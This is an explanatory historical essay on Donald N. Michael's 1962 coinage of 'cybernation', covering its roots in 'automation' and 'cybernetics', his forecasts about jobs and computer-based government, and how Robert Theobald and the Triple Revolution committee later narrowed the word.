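# Donald N. Michael and the word "cybernation"

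## Automation, cybernetics and the word Michael made from them

Cybernation is a name for automatic machinery and computers together. The American social psychologist Donald N. Michael formed the word from the existing words "automation" and "cybernetics", and introduced it in January 1962 in a 48-page report, *Cybernation: The Silent Conquest*. In it he forecast how the two technologies would change work, leisure and government in the United States over about the next twenty years. The word was part of the American dispute of the 1960s over machines and jobs. Several people who took it up after Michael used it more narrowly than he had, to mean computers controlling automated machinery, and a reader who looks it up today will probably find a definition close to theirs.

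### Michael and the Center

Michael came to the subject from the study of attitudes and group behavior. In Cynthia Selin and Napier Collyns's bibliography of his work, the entries for the 1950s include experiments on how audiences learn from films, papers on how civilians would behave under atomic attack, and advice on keeping space crews content. They also include "Cybernetics and Human Behavior", a 1954 paper for an Army medical course, so he knew the older word at least eight years before he made a new one from it. In March 1960 he reviewed a novel by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, for the journal *Science*. He also knew the people who planned with computers, and in 1957 he published an article on why social scientists were of limited use in military systems analysis. He cites that article in the 1962 report. His largest work just before the report was a study of the social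 implications of peaceful space activities, which The Online Books Page lists jointly under the Brookings Institution, NASA and a committee of the House of Representatives.

By early 1962 Michael was director of planning and programs at the Peace Research Institute in Washington and had been a consultant to UNESCO, the Department of Defense and NASA. These details come from a note in *Computers and Automation* (1962), a trade monthly that reprinted his whole report in March and misspelled his name as "Michaels".

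His publisher was the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions in Santa Barbara, California, an offshoot of a foundation called the Fund for the Republic. Robert M. Hutchins ran the Fund and chaired the Center's consultants, who included the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, the physicist I. I. Rabi, the Supreme Court justice William O. Douglas and Henry Luce, the editor-in-chief of *Time*. The Center gave away sample copies and placed no restrictions on the use of the text, which must have helped the word to travel. The *New York Times* ran an editorial on the report, "Is Man Obsolete?", on January 30, and a second printing followed in March. (Selin and Collyns date the report to February. The editorial makes January, the date printed in the report itself, the safer choice.)

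### Two words he inherited

The word "automation" was about fifteen years old. The computer scientist David Hemmendinger, who collected what he could find on its origin for a mailing list of computing historians, reports that Del S. Harder started an Automation Department at Ford in 1947. Some writers credit Harder with coining the word, but Hemmendinger found that they give no evidence of a precise origin and no date before 1946 for Harder's use of it. At Ford, the word mainly meant the mechanical handling of parts between machines.

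John Diebold, a management consultant whose book on automation came out in 1952, meant more by the word. In a 1959 pamphlet that Michael quotes, Diebold calls automation a way of "thinking as much as it is a way of doing". Diebold's planner treats the entire process as a single system, rather than improving its machines one at a time as earlier planners had, and may redesign the product so that machines can make it. Michael gives the example of bricklaying. Someone could invent an automatic bricklayer, but a builder who thought as Diebold did would prefer to design houses that need no bricklaying. Electronics firms had already done something equivalent with the printed circuit, which removed most of the wiring that a machine would otherwise have had to do.

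Diebold applied this to any "production or information-handling process", so his use of "automation" already covered offices as well as factories. Much ordinary usage did too. A congressional subcommittee's hearings, published in 1960 as *New Views on Automation*, included testimony about a clothing chain's computer. In the same year, Wiener discussed machines that learn to play checkers in an article called "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation". In 1961, a reader could not tell from the word alone whether a writer meant a conveyor at Ford, a computer in an insurance office, or both.

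The origin of "cybernetics" is better documented. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained the name in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, in a passage that Language Log's *And now the cyber is so big* reprints. He and a group around the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth had come to think that problems of communication and control were essentially the same in machines and in living tissue, but they had no common vocabulary for these problems and no name for the field. They chose "cybernetics", from the Greek *kybernetes* (steersman), to cover all of "control and communication theory, whether in the machine or in the animal". Wiener wanted the name to acknowledge an 1868 article by James Clerk Maxwell, which he considered the first significant paper on feedback. The article was about governors, the devices that hold an engine to a steady speed, and "governor"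 comes from the same Greek word through Latin.

Feedback means using information about a system's results to correct its next action. A steersman uses it when he sees the bow swing off course and turns the wheel, and a governor uses it when it reduces the steam to an engine that is running too fast. In 1834 the physicist André-Marie Ampère used a French form, *cybernétique*, for the art of governing, according to the *Oxford English Dictionary* entry copied at oook.info. Wiener's field, however, had little to do with politics. When a department store gave Wiener an award in 1949, the *New York Herald Tribune* described the new science as the study of control mechanisms in machines and in the human nervous system (quoted in Wordorigins' *cyber-*, 2020).

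### The definition

Michael begins by describing two classes of device, which he defines by the human abilities they replace or improve on. One class performs sensing and motor tasks automatically, and he says that people usually mean these devices when they speak of "automation". The other performs routine or complex logical and decision-making tasks at very high speed, and people usually call these devices "computers".

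He then says that the two classes overlap, and arranges them along a continuum. Automatic producers of material objects are at one end, and sophisticated analyzers and interpreters of complex data are at the other. His second group includes machines that learn, such as the checkers program and Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, a device that learned on its own to recognize shapes. He places mixed systems, in which a computer controls a complicated physical process, between the two ends.

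In a footnote to this passage, Michael introduces "cybernation" to refer to both automation and computers. He wants a new word because repeating both terms each time would be awkward, and using either alone for both ends of the continuum would create what he calls semantic difficulties. "Automation" would have to cover a machine that only handles data, and "computers" a machine that only handles metal. He considers the coinage legitimate "at least to the extent" that it derives from "cybernetics".

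Both reasons are matters of convenience. The footnote doesn't require the two kinds of device to be connected, or one to control the other. Michael believed that the change they brought might be a difference in kind, but he argued for that separately, and a reader could reject that claim and still find the word useful.

### The definition applied to Michael's own cases

One of Michael's examples is an automatic lathe, which he takes from testimony that Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers, gave to Congress in 1955. The lathe gauges each part as it makes it and resets its cutting tools to allow for wear. When the tools have worn down to a fixed limit, it replaces them with sharp ones. It loads and unloads its own work, and can run for five to eight hours with only an occasional check that parts are reaching the loading mechanism. This is feedback in Wiener's sense, as clear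 a case as the governor. But Reuther mentions no computer, and the closest the lathe comes to making a decision is comparing a tool's condition with a preset limit. Michael still presents it as an example of what cybernation offers managers, and it fits his definition, because sensing and motor devices count by themselves.

His next example is the Grayson-Robinson clothing chain, which had more than 100 stores. The stores sent in punched sales tags every day, and the company converted them to punchcards for a computer. About 60 percent of a week's sales data came in during the week and the rest on the following Monday. By Wednesday afternoon the computer had finished reports by style, department and price, including reports on stock that was not selling. Michael says that the example combines feedback with display. The feedback is looser than the lathe's, however, because the computer only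 supplies figures and someone in the company decides what to do about them. The system still counts as cybernation because it uses a computer.

The TransfeRobot is harder to classify. U.S. Industries sold this mechanical arm for $2,500, and customers could fit it with different fingers and jaws. At the Westclox factory in La Salle, Illinois, it oiled eight bearings of a clock assembly in one second as the clocks passed on a conveyor. In a car plant, it fed steering parts to a trimming press and controlled the press. Michael lists it among automatic fabricators, near the material pole, yet the *New York Times* report he quotes attributes its movements to a "self-contained electronic brain", which sounds like a device from the other class. The maker described it more plainly, in the issue of *Computers and Automation* that reprinted Michael's report, as a low-cost automation device for assembly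 lines. Michael does not have to decide whether the control unit was a computer, because "cybernation" covers the arm either way.

In an oil refinery, the two classes of device work together. Instruments feed data about the process to a computer, which interprets the data and adjusts the operations. This is the only one of Michael's main cases that would still clearly count if "cybernation" meant computers controlling automated machinery. Robert Theobald and other critics of the economy soon used the word in roughly that way, and Dictionary.com defines *cybernation* as the use of computers to control automatic processes, especially in manufacturing. That definition would exclude Reuther's lathe, which has no computer, and the clothing chain, which has no process to control.

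Michael puts the processing of social security records in the middle of his continuum, beside the refinery and straightforward tabulations of census data. This is slightly inconsistent with his account of the two classes, because a machine that tabulates records has no motor task beyond handling its own cards and tapes and is therefore simply a computer doing routine work. He seems to have placed it in the middle because its results give people a basis for "controlling, or at least understanding" what is going on, and because it is less sophisticated than the analyzers at the far pole. He has then arranged his devices by two standards at once, what they handle and how sophisticated they are. The word "cybernation" still applies to every position on the continuum, but the continuum is too rough to serve as a scale.

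The definition also has no clear lower limit. Michael cites a vending machine on trial at Macy's that sold 36 items, gave change and rejected counterfeit bills. It meets the definition because it both senses and moves. He never says how much sensing a machine must do to count as more than ordinary machinery, and anyone who wanted to measure the growth of cybernation would have to settle that first.

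### How it differs from its parent words

Michael uses "cybernation" to mean automation and computers together. To a writer who followed Diebold, "automation" and "cybernation" would have meant nearly the same thing, and Michael's word could look redundant. A separate word is useful only if "automation" refers just to sensing and motor devices, as it does for Michael.

Cybernetics is a theory, while cybernation is equipment and the way people use it. The theory covers living things as well as machines, and the same mathematics is supposed to describe a ship's steering engine and a nervous system. Cybernation does not include animals, and a factory owner could install the equipment without having heard of Wiener.

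Michael tries to tie the two more closely, asserting that the theory and practice of cybernetics underlie "all systematic design and application" of automation and computers. This is the least convincing claim in the footnote. Feedback plainly governs the lathe and the refinery, but a machine that adds up census returns works through a list of instructions, and it is hard to see what a theory of control contributes to that. One can defend the claim by counting all handling of data as communication, the other half of Wiener's field, but then we learn very little from it about how anyone designed the machines.

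### Where Michael's usage slips

Michael soon departed from his definition, using "cybernation" for the spread of the two kinds of machine it had named. Within a few pages cybernation "advances", and later it moves into the territory of middle managers and expands its domain. He also calls it "by nature the sort of process" that organizations introduce selectively. He forms a verb from it, writing that the Soviet Union was trying to "cybernate" its economy and wondering whether firms would ever "decybernate", and he applies the adjective to whole societies and generations. The *Oxford English Dictionary* entry copied at oook.info reflects this drift, with a definition that includes the "theory, practice, or condition of control by machines". Michael's footnote mentions theory only in connection with cybernetics, and it does not make control a requirement.

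Michael also keeps using the older words. He still writes "automation and computers" in full, the repetition he had set out to avoid, and he often uses "automation" where the argument calls for the wider term, for instance when he discusses who should decide where firms may introduce it. He inserts "[cybernation]" into a quotation from Wiener's 1960 article, so that Wiener appears to discuss a category that did not exist when he wrote. Near the end, Michael predicts a small, separate society of people in close rapport with advanced computers, whom he calls "cyberneticians". That word already meant people who practice Wiener's science, and the dictionary entry for "cybernetics" at oook.info quotes the *Times Literary Supplement* using it that way in January 1961.

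Most of Michael's inflections of the word are harmless, but his shift from equipment to process matters more. Machines can be counted, as when Michael reports that the federal government was using 524 computers, but a process that advances through society is much harder to count. When he attributes lost jobs to cybernation, it is not always clear whether he means particular devices or the general trend.

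### Did he coin it?

Michael claims the word as his own coinage, writing "we invent the term", and the dictionary evidence supports him. In the entry at oook.info, the earliest citation for "cybernation" is the title of his report. The next is from the British magazine *Punch* of February 7, 1962, which remarked that the word was already "becoming a dirty word in America". Dictionary.com gives only a range, 1960 to 1965. Other words from the same root appeared shortly before. Wordorigins' history dates "cyborg" to May 1960 and "Cybertron", Raytheon's trade name for a learning machine, to August 1961, but it omits "cybernation", so it is not a complete list.

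A first citation shows only the earliest example that a dictionary's readers happened to record. The same entry's earliest example of "cybernated" comes from the *Catholic Gazette* of November 1962, ten months after Michael had used that adjective throughout his report. Explanations written when the word was new are better evidence. The editors of *Computers and Automation*, who had published under that double title for years, told their readers that Michael had combined the two terms into one. They would hardly have needed to explain the word if it had already been common in the computer trade. Mattick (1962), a review of automation's effects by the Marxist writer Paul Mattick, also explains "cybernation" as Michael's term for both together.

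Selin and Collyns list a telegram about the "Cybernation pamphlet" dated February 14, 1961, almost a year before publication, but the year is most likely a slip for 1962. Michael's notes cite newspaper articles from as late as July 23, 1961, so the pamphlet was not finished that February. Someone may have combined the same two words earlier, in print or in conversation, but no example has turned up in these sources.

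## What Michael argued that cybernation would do

Michael begins by disagreeing with both optimists and pessimists, who often describe automation as merely the latest stage in a long history of labor-saving machines. He sees "a very good possibility" that it is "so different in degree as to be a profound difference in kind". He does not measure the difference in degree or say how large it must be to count as a difference in kind. As evidence, he says the new systems can correct their own errors, search their memories, make judgments from instructions and learn from experience, so they can replace people in tasks that earlier machines did not do.

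Using one word for both automatic machine tools and computers matters because Michael's case is strongest if factory and office work shrink at once. People who were untroubled by the loss of factory jobs commonly argued that service industries would absorb the workers. Automatic machine tools alone do not undermine that argument, and computers in offices would be less of a worry if factories were still hiring. Michael never spells out this connection, but he goes through the places where a displaced worker might look for another job and argues that machines will spread to nearly all of them.

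### Five assumptions

In a footnote, Michael lists his assumptions about the next twenty years or so. International relations will derive from the same general conditions as in 1962. The weapons industries will continue to support a major share of the economy. Other technologies, including psychology and medicine, will produce major discoveries that people put to use. Population and giant urban areas will keep growing. Underlying social attitudes and public and private goals will not shift in any major way. Mattick took these assumptions to mean that the trends of the previous ten years would largely continue.

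The assumption about attitudes matters most, because it makes the forecast conditional on Americans continuing to think about work, profit and planning as they did in 1962. This assumption is hard to reconcile with Michael's last chapter, where he says that attitudes toward work, play and social responsibility "will have changed greatly" within the same twenty years. Perhaps he meant to exclude only changes not caused by cybernation, but he does not say so.

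### Why organizations would adopt it

Michael thought firms would have little choice but to adopt cybernation, because a company that replaced people with machines often had lower costs, and its competitors had to follow or lose business. He extended the point to nations, since European and Soviet products were competing with American ones. In a November 1965 letter to The New York Review of Books, he again argued that as some organizations learned to use the techniques well, others would have to follow.

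Michael added that managers with fewer employees would have fewer union negotiations and overlong coffee breaks to handle, and that computers would give them current information and forecasts of the results of their decisions. He also expected 80 million more Americans in twenty years but only 20 percent more workers, so much of the growth in production would have to come from machines.

The government had its own reason for using computers, a mass of figures that it could not otherwise process in time. Michael's count of 524 federal computers was already old when he published it. The count came from a June 1960 inventory, and the estimate for June 1962 was 1,006, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Use of Electronic Data Processing Equipment*.

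Most of this would be equally true of any machine that cut costs, and the argument about competition would have applied just as well in 1900. Combining computers with automatic machinery adds something to only one of Michael's advantages, freedom of location. When a computer can control automatic machinery from a distance, a firm can put its plants near cheap labor or raw materials and coordinate them from somewhere else.

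### Jobs in factories, offices and management

Michael's factory figures come mostly from unions and magazines. Unions put the loss of blue-collar jobs in manufacturing at 1.5 million over six years. For several industries he quotes *The Automation Jobless*, a February 1961 article in Time, which reported, for example, that chemical companies had cut production jobs by 3 percent since 1956 while raising output by 27 percent. He leaves out the article's warning that no one had yet separated the jobs lost to automation from those lost to the general drop in business. Michael worried especially about Black workers, whose steadiest employment had been on docks and in factories and mines, and who also faced biased hiring and poor schooling.

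In services, he writes, the Census Bureau used 50 statisticians in 1960 for tabulations that had required 4,100 in 1950, and the Bell System handled 50 percent more calls than ten years earlier with 10 percent more personnel. He gives no source for either comparison, but both are in the same Time article, which called the 50 "people" rather than statisticians.

The census shows the two technologies working together. According to the Nebraska Library Commission, a machine called FOSDIC read filled-in circles from microfilmed questionnaires and put the data on magnetic tape for the computers, at 3,000 items a minute. Clerks had previously punched this information into cards, so some of the labor saved was probably clerical rather than statistical. This combination of sensing and computing gives Michael a better reason than he states for placing census work in the middle of his continuum. But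 the example is weaker evidence of a difference in kind, because Ruggles and Magnuson, in *Census Technology, Politics, and Institutional Change, 1790-2020*, count two disruptive shifts in how the bureau captured its data, and the first came in 1890 with punch cards and electrical tabulators.

Michael considers "not to hire rather than to fire" one of the chief effects on employment, and the Bell figures illustrate it. At the old ratio of staff to calls, Bell would have needed 50 percent more people. It added only 10 percent, so it never created jobs equal to 40 percent of its original workforce, and it need not have dismissed anyone. (This assumes that customers would have made as many calls if each had required as much labor as before.) The idea was not Michael's own. Time had already used the heading "Not Fired, Just Not Hired" and quoted a congressman, Elmer Holland, making the same point.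 Both called the cause "automation", and the point can be made equally well with that word.

If employers mainly stop hiring, people just entering the labor market suffer first. Michael cited an estimate that 26 million adolescents would look for work during the 1960s. He expected 30 percent of adolescents to drop out of high school, and about 30 percent of dropouts were already unemployed. He feared that idle young people would turn to crime, and that unemployed adults would volunteer to help suppress them.

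Some of the losses of service jobs he predicted have little to do with cybernation. Drip-dry clothes and self-service laundries reduce the work of cleaners, but they need neither a computer nor an automatic sensing device. His prediction about bank tellers is a better example of cybernation. He expected that within two decades a computer would recognize fingerprints and check them against a nationwide credit rating, eliminating jobs that depend on identifying a customer.

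Michael's argument about middle managers relies on a 1958 article in the *Harvard Business Review* by Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler. They predicted that computers would let top managers take back much of the planning, while many jobs in the middle became routine and lost pay and status. Michael asks where these managers could go, since other firms would have to computerize too, government was doing the same, and there was little room at the top. Leavitt and Whisler called the cause "information technology", and their prediction depends only on computers.

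Michael did not expect machines to put doctors and lawyers out of work. Computers could take over routine parts of diagnosis and legal research, but many doctors and lawyers were working 60 hours a week or more. He concluded that the professions would not need enough new members to absorb the people displaced from other jobs, few of whom could qualify anyway.

In the 1965 letter to The New York Review of Books, Michael explained that he had written "disrupt" rather than "unemploy" in a later book, *The Next Generation*, because he wanted to include people who kept their jobs but whose work changed radically in content and status. This broader meaning fits his account of middle managers better than a forecast of mass unemployment does.

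### Retraining, shorter hours and public works

Michael doubted that retraining would be enough. It had worked for some office staff, but he quoted Max Horton, Michigan's director of employment security, who asked whether people would have jobs waiting once they were retrained. Two-thirds of the unskilled and semiskilled unemployed had not finished high school. California's new retraining program had drawn 100 applicants in six months. Both points come from the Time article, but Michael added that if machines were also reducing service work, no one could say what service workers should retrain for.

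Shorter hours at the same pay would help in some cases. If 80 people can now do what 100 did, a firm can keep all 100 and cut everyone's hours by a fifth. This fails when the task disappears or the new task requires different talents. Michael expected those cases to become more common as cybernation grew more sophisticated.

Michael was more hopeful about public works, because there was plenty of useful work to do and such programs might stimulate private hiring. But they would require continuous central planning of money, projects and places, and the public payroll would stay very large if private hiring did not recover. He pointed out that businesses that promoted cybernation in the name of free enterprise might end up with much less free enterprise.

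Even successful measures would leave people with free time. Michael thought that skilled and well-paid workers would use it well, while overworked professionals would get hardly any. He saw the problem as low-paid employees on short hours, who would probably look for second jobs. Those who found none would have neither the money nor the training for new pursuits. He also thought unemployment might cut consumer spending so much that firms could no longer afford the machines. That would slow cybernation, but firms would still face the pressures that had made them want it.

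### Government by computer

Michael describes a threat to democracy that begins with unequal access to information. Government problems involve so much data that only computers can process it in time for the government to act. Only the government can collect most of that data or pay for the largest computer installations, and much of what goes into the programs is confidential. People with privileged access to information when it is needed can gain and keep power.

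He then supposes that rival parties have the government's raw data and programs, and computers of their own. Most citizens would still be unable to judge one program against another. Military planning already posed this problem in 1962. Planners ran computer games to estimate the likely results of a policy, and the estimates depended on assumptions about weapons and the enemy's behavior. A voter who did not understand the assumptions could not evaluate the result, and Michael says that some military officers could not either.

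Serious debate would then be left to a small part of the public, which Michael expected to split. One side would accuse its opponents of ignoring computer-based facts, and the other would reply that the facts were beside the moral or political point. More leisure would not help, since people with time for politics might still be unable to contribute to policy. He concluded that a population absorbed in private recreation might simply accept a governing elite.

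Michael's other concern is that planners will favor whatever a computer can handle. His best example is planning for survival after a nuclear attack. Planners concentrated on the parts that computers could analyze, and neglected psychological and social disorganization because they could not conveniently treat it as statistics. If this became a habit, planners would choose goals for society that suited people as a mass, and individuals would count for less.

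The nuclear example is convincing because Michael had worked on civilian behavior under attack. He had less support for his suggestion that computer-based government may recruit authoritarian personalities. For the claim that systems analysts have trouble with the less logical side of society, he cited only his own 1957 article. He also conceded that the average intelligent person already had little basis for judging between economists who disagreed, so computers would worsen a difficulty that voters have with experts of any kind. He hoped, however, that statistical models, which take years to work out, might encourage governments to plan beyond the fiscal year.

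This whole argument is about computers, and Michael mostly uses that word in these pages. He brings in automation at two points. He expects planners to use computers to find work for the people whom cybernation has displaced, so the same people would lose their jobs to machines and then be counted in the planners' data. He also suggests that the whole trend toward cybernation can be seen as an effort to remove human variability, both from work and from what people want to buy. That claim needs a word that covers both computers and automation, but he does not develop it.

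### Machines that think

Michael's evidence that machines would soon think comes from two sources. The first is Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener explains that a simple game-playing program gives fixed weights to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, and chooses the move with the best total. A learning program also examines the record of past games, works out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses, and then uses them. After 10 to 20 hours of this, a checkers program could beat its programmer. Wiener concludes that such machines show originality and are not completely under their maker's control.

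The second source is Rosenblatt's Perceptron. Michael writes that it could teach itself generalizations about what it recognized, and that no one could predict how well it would do as it learned. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, describes it more modestly, as able to get better at recognizing numbers and letters.

From these cases Michael forecasts that within two decades machines outside the laboratory will do "a credible job of original thinking", as good as what employers expect of most middle-level people. The forecast goes well beyond his evidence, which shows that some programs behave in ways their designers did not foresee. A machine can be unpredictable without being capable of original thinking at that level.

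Michael then quotes Wiener's warning about control, replacing Wiener's word "automatization" with "[cybernation]". Wiener wrote that with a programming technique of automatization, the designer and operator do not effectively understand many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions. Being able to switch the machine off is then not enough, because the operator may not learn in time that they should. Wiener's examples include a bottle factory that is set to maximum output and bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles, so he was not writing only about computers. But Michael's word still extends the warning too far, because his category includes Reuther's lathe, whose steps its operator understands.

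Just before this passage, Wiener says that for a long time there will be some level at which the brain is better than the machine, though that level may keep rising. Michael leaves this out and says that no one can know where the process will stop. He also does not mention the reply to Wiener that Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who wrote the checkers program, published in *Science* in September 1960. In an extract at Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel insists that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

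Wiener's point was about time, and Samuel's reply does not quite answer it. Samuel told Burck that the program won by memory, accuracy and speed, doing in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. A programmer who needs years to check a move cannot intervene before the machine acts, even though he specified the rules.

Whether machines can think does not determine what happens to employment. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) expected research in the field to reduce technological unemployment, and the sociologist Daniel Bell later drew a similar distinction in criticizing Michael in The New York Review of Books. Michael's account of middle management depends only on computers taking over routine decisions.

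### Why control would come too late

Organizations would introduce cybernation selectively, so its ill effects would first appear in particular firms and towns, and the firms, and perhaps the government, would not see a national problem. The harm would also be delayed, because employers would often just not hire new workers, and changes in trade or general business could hide it. By the time anyone could confidently blame cybernation, the equipment would already be running. A firm that wanted to go back would have to pay to remove it and rebuild the older system, without knowing whether its competitors would do the same.

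Officials in Washington were somewhat more alert than this suggests. In February 1961, as Time reported, Labor Secretary Arthur Goldberg set up a group to find out how much technological change had contributed to unemployment, and Holland's subcommittee was about to study the matter. But neither inquiry amounted to a policy, and Michael's point about the cost of reversal would hold for any expensive equipment.

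Michael rejects a moratorium on developing cybernation, arguing that it would stop most new technology and leave a country unable to compete. Many sciences depended on computers to accumulate knowledge, while better computers required research in almost every science and parts usually made by automatic methods. A single word for computers and automation is useful here, because each helps to produce the other and a ban on one would hold back both. But the word also obscures partial measures, such as restricting particular uses while leaving research alone. Michael considers permitting cybernation only where the national interest requires it, but objects that officials would have to decide what the national interest was, which raises most of the same problems.

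He had little faith in the people who might exercise control. Federal regulatory agencies had seldom used their powers vigorously, and he saw no reason to think that Congress would approve a strong new one before the crisis it was meant to prevent. Officials would have to rely on ambiguous estimates of jobs not created to justify interfering. Unions might press for action, but they would be losing members as the same machines replaced workers. Competing companies were unlikely to agree on restraint, and antitrust law would forbid them to cooperate if they did. Michael still thought some sort of control would be necessary. He proposed an immediate program of "economic and social first aid" for the adults and adolescents whom better planning would reach too late, but did not say what it should contain.

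## How Theobald, the Triple Revolution committee and others used the word

Michael's report reached the front page of the *New York Times* on January 29, 1962, under the headline "Automation Report Sees Vast Job Loss" (quoted in Bassett and Roberts, *Automation Now and Then*, 2019). The headline used the older word, and readers had to send for the pamphlet or find a magazine to see "cybernation". *Computers and Automation* printed the report's full title on its March cover, but its news pages still used "automation". In the same issue, U.S. Industries, the maker of the TransfeRobot, promised to pay "dues" of $25 to $1,000 on each automated machine in its first year, for a foundation to help displaced workers.

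The socialist quarterly *Dissent* took up the word at once in an article called *Cybernation: The Trauma that Awaits Us*. The writer found it hard to imagine that anything else from those months threw as harsh a light on the future as Michael's work, and reproduced both halves of his definition. But the article opens with jobs. President Kennedy had objected when electrical workers won a 25-hour week, and *Dissent* replied that the question would soon be whether industrial workers had any hours at all. It blamed "automated devices", which are only half of what Michael's definition covered.

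The narrower meaning appeared within the year. Mattick reported Michael's definition correctly and, without changing it, added that automation and computers "usually go together" when firms apply cybernetics to production. In November 1962 the *Catholic Gazette* went further, saying that a society is cybernated when computers control the machines and human operators become unnecessary.

### Theobald's engine block

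Robert Theobald, a consulting economist in New York already known for his views on abundance, turned that description into a definition. On May 11, 1963, *The Nation* devoted a whole issue to his nine-chapter essay on abundance, which became the book *Free Men and Free Markets* later that year. According to The Nation's *This Week in 'Nation' History*, Theobald argued that scarcity was no longer the main economic problem, and that new technology would free so much labor and capital that, without radical changes, the rich would take all the benefits. He thought no conceivable rate of growth would stop unemployment from rising.

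Theobald (1964) explained his choice of word in *Cybernation and Human Rights*, an essay for the magazine *Liberation*. He denied using "cybernation" to make his ideas seem new. Automation, he said, meant that a series of machines turned a block of metal into a finished engine block with no human help. Such machines did some things fast and well, but their inflexibility limited the number of people they could put out of work. Cybernation meant linking automated machinery to a computer that controlled it. A few people at computers could then run the whole system, and the latest machines could practically repair themselves.

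Theobald doesn't say where the flexibility comes from, but the obvious source is the program. To make a different engine block on a fixed line, engineers have to rebuild the line, while a computer-controlled line needs only new instructions, as long as its machines can carry them out. This is a real difference, and it gives "cybernation" a meaning that "automation" doesn't already have. But it also excludes some of what Michael meant by the word. He had listed engine blocks among the things that automation was already making, so he counted as cybernation the same production line that Theobald treats as its opposite.

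Theobald's meaning also excludes computers that control no machinery. Yet he expected machine systems to take over all repetitive tasks in production, mental as well as physical. If the mental tasks include keeping the accounts, his forecast fits only Michael's wider meaning of "cybernation".

His argument for a guaranteed income has three steps. First, machines will do nearly all the work. He reports that some unnamed authorities expected conventional jobs for only 10 percent of the labor force, or even 2 percent. Second, the same machines can produce effectively unlimited goods and services. Third, people without jobs will have no money to buy what the machines could make, unless society gives them an income that doesn't depend on work. He welcomed the end of most work as "the lifting of the curse of Adam", because people would no longer have to work for a living.

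He wanted the Constitution to give everyone an absolute right to an income adequate for a life with dignity, which no agency or court could suspend. He called the guarantee a prerequisite rather than a solution, and said society would still have to educate everyone fully. He thought a student's work was at least as relevant as a factory worker's, so he proposed paying students a salary, perhaps from age 14. He also wanted medical care regardless of income, and several new rights that have little to do with computers, such as the right to buy from any seller.

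As evidence of abundance, Theobald estimated that the country could have produced about $60 billion more in goods and services for the past eight years if people had had the means to buy them. He expected the yearly addition to its capacity to rise from $30 billion to $150 billion by the end of the century. The $60 billion estimate supports the income guarantee better than it supports cybernation. Factories stand idle in any slump because they lack customers, with or without computers, and a country with that much spare capacity could afford to help its poor whatever the cause. His claim that aiming at a job for everybody was "obsolete" does need cybernation, and it depends on the 10 percent and 2 percent figures. Time's *The Cybernated Generation* attributed the 2 percent figure to "some of the more radical prophets". The article used "cybernated" in its headline but "automation" when it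 discussed the future of work.

### The Triple Revolution

Five months before that essay, Theobald had joined a group that used the word in a memorandum to President Johnson called "The Triple Revolution". Twenty-six people signed the cover letter on March 22, 1964, including the economist Gunnar Myrdal (who agreed with the memorandum broadly, "though not entirely"), the chemist Linus Pauling, the student leaders Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin, and James Boggs, a Black auto worker and writer from Detroit. The printed memorandum has more names, among them Irving Howe, the editor of *Dissent*, but Michael did not sign. The group called itself the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) and gave its address as Box 4068, Santa Barbara, where readers had also ordered Michael's report. One of its members, W. H. Ferry, was a vice-president of the Fund for the Republic, which ran the Center.

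The three revolutions were in cybernation, weaponry and human rights. The committee attributed the first to "the combination of the computer and the automated self-regulating machine", which created a system of almost unlimited capacity that needed less and less human labor. Bassett and Roberts think this definition largely follows Michael's. It has the same two elements, but Michael used the word for either one alone, while the committee used it only for the combination. The committee also included its forecast in the definition, so a reader who accepted the definition had already accepted a good part of the argument about unlimited output.

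The committee argued that Americans got the right to consume through their jobs, so people without jobs had a minimal income and bought little. Firms then made fewer goods, and other workers lost their jobs and also bought less. The committee believed that cybernation would make this cycle permanent, because machines would produce more with fewer workers, while the people they displaced depended on unemployment insurance and welfare. It concluded that the "traditional link between jobs and incomes" was breaking, and that keeping the link had become the main limit on production. It proposed a remedy close to Theobald's, an adequate income for every individual and family "as a matter of right", to replace the existing mix of relief programs.

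The committee knew that this would take time, and added nine proposals for the transition:

1. A large expansion of education, including federal programs to train 100,000 more teachers a year.
2. Public works costing $2 billion or more a year.
3. Low-cost housing, at 700,000 to a million units a year.
4. Rapid transit within and between cities.
5. A public power system using coal from distressed areas.
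6. New community or educational uses for obsolete military bases.
7. Tax reform to redistribute income, with more use of an excess profits tax.
8. A wider role for unions, which would bargain for displaced workers and organize the unemployed.
9. Government licensing to regulate "the speed and direction of cybernation", supported by minimum wages and taxes.

Most of the nine proposals would create jobs, even though the document was about the end of jobs. Theobald and Boggs objected in a footnote that machines would fill any new conventional jobs, and that people would turn to new forms of "work" and "leisure". On this view, the proposals suited the old economy of scarcity better than the transition to abundance. Boggs had another reason to be unsentimental about employment. Bassett and Roberts explain that unions had accepted Black workers only grudgingly, so praise for the dignity of labor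 was unconvincing to people who had been the last to be hired and would probably be the first to lose their jobs.

The footnote is right about the logic, but the other signers did not promise full employment. They estimated that every billion dollars of public works would create 150,000 to 200,000 jobs. Spending $2 billion a year would therefore create at most 400,000 jobs, a tenth of the four million people officially counted as unemployed, and the committee said it would be "deceptive" to present such spending as a route to full employment. In the memorandum, the committee treats the right to an income as the essential commitment and the jobs as a help during the transition. Elrod (2018), writing in *Dissent*, instead describes income supports as secondary to government jobs, which fits the length of the list but not the priority the committee stated.

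### The committee and Michael

Michael and the committee agreed that cybernation would continue and that the country would have to plan for it. They differed over what people would do afterwards. The committee expected teaching, learning and other activities "commonly thought of as non-economic" to occupy many of the people no longer needed for production. Michael had asked what people of ordinary ability would do "all their long lives", and observed that no one had seriously worked out what activities could engage most adults for most of their lives. He thought many would work short hours in public jobs that the government refused to cybernate for fear of unemployment, whereas the committee was as keen to cybernate the public sector as the private one.

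They also drew opposite conclusions about democracy. The committee saw cybernation as "the road out of want" and thought people who no longer had to toil would be free to become citizens. Michael had doubted that even college graduates would understand the world they lived in. If people found no meaning in that world, he feared a war that would be fought against a foreign enemy but really meant to destroy the technology. The committee proposed planning bodies under democratic control at every level of government. It did not explain how ordinary citizens would judge plans that came out of a computer, which was Michael's main political worry.

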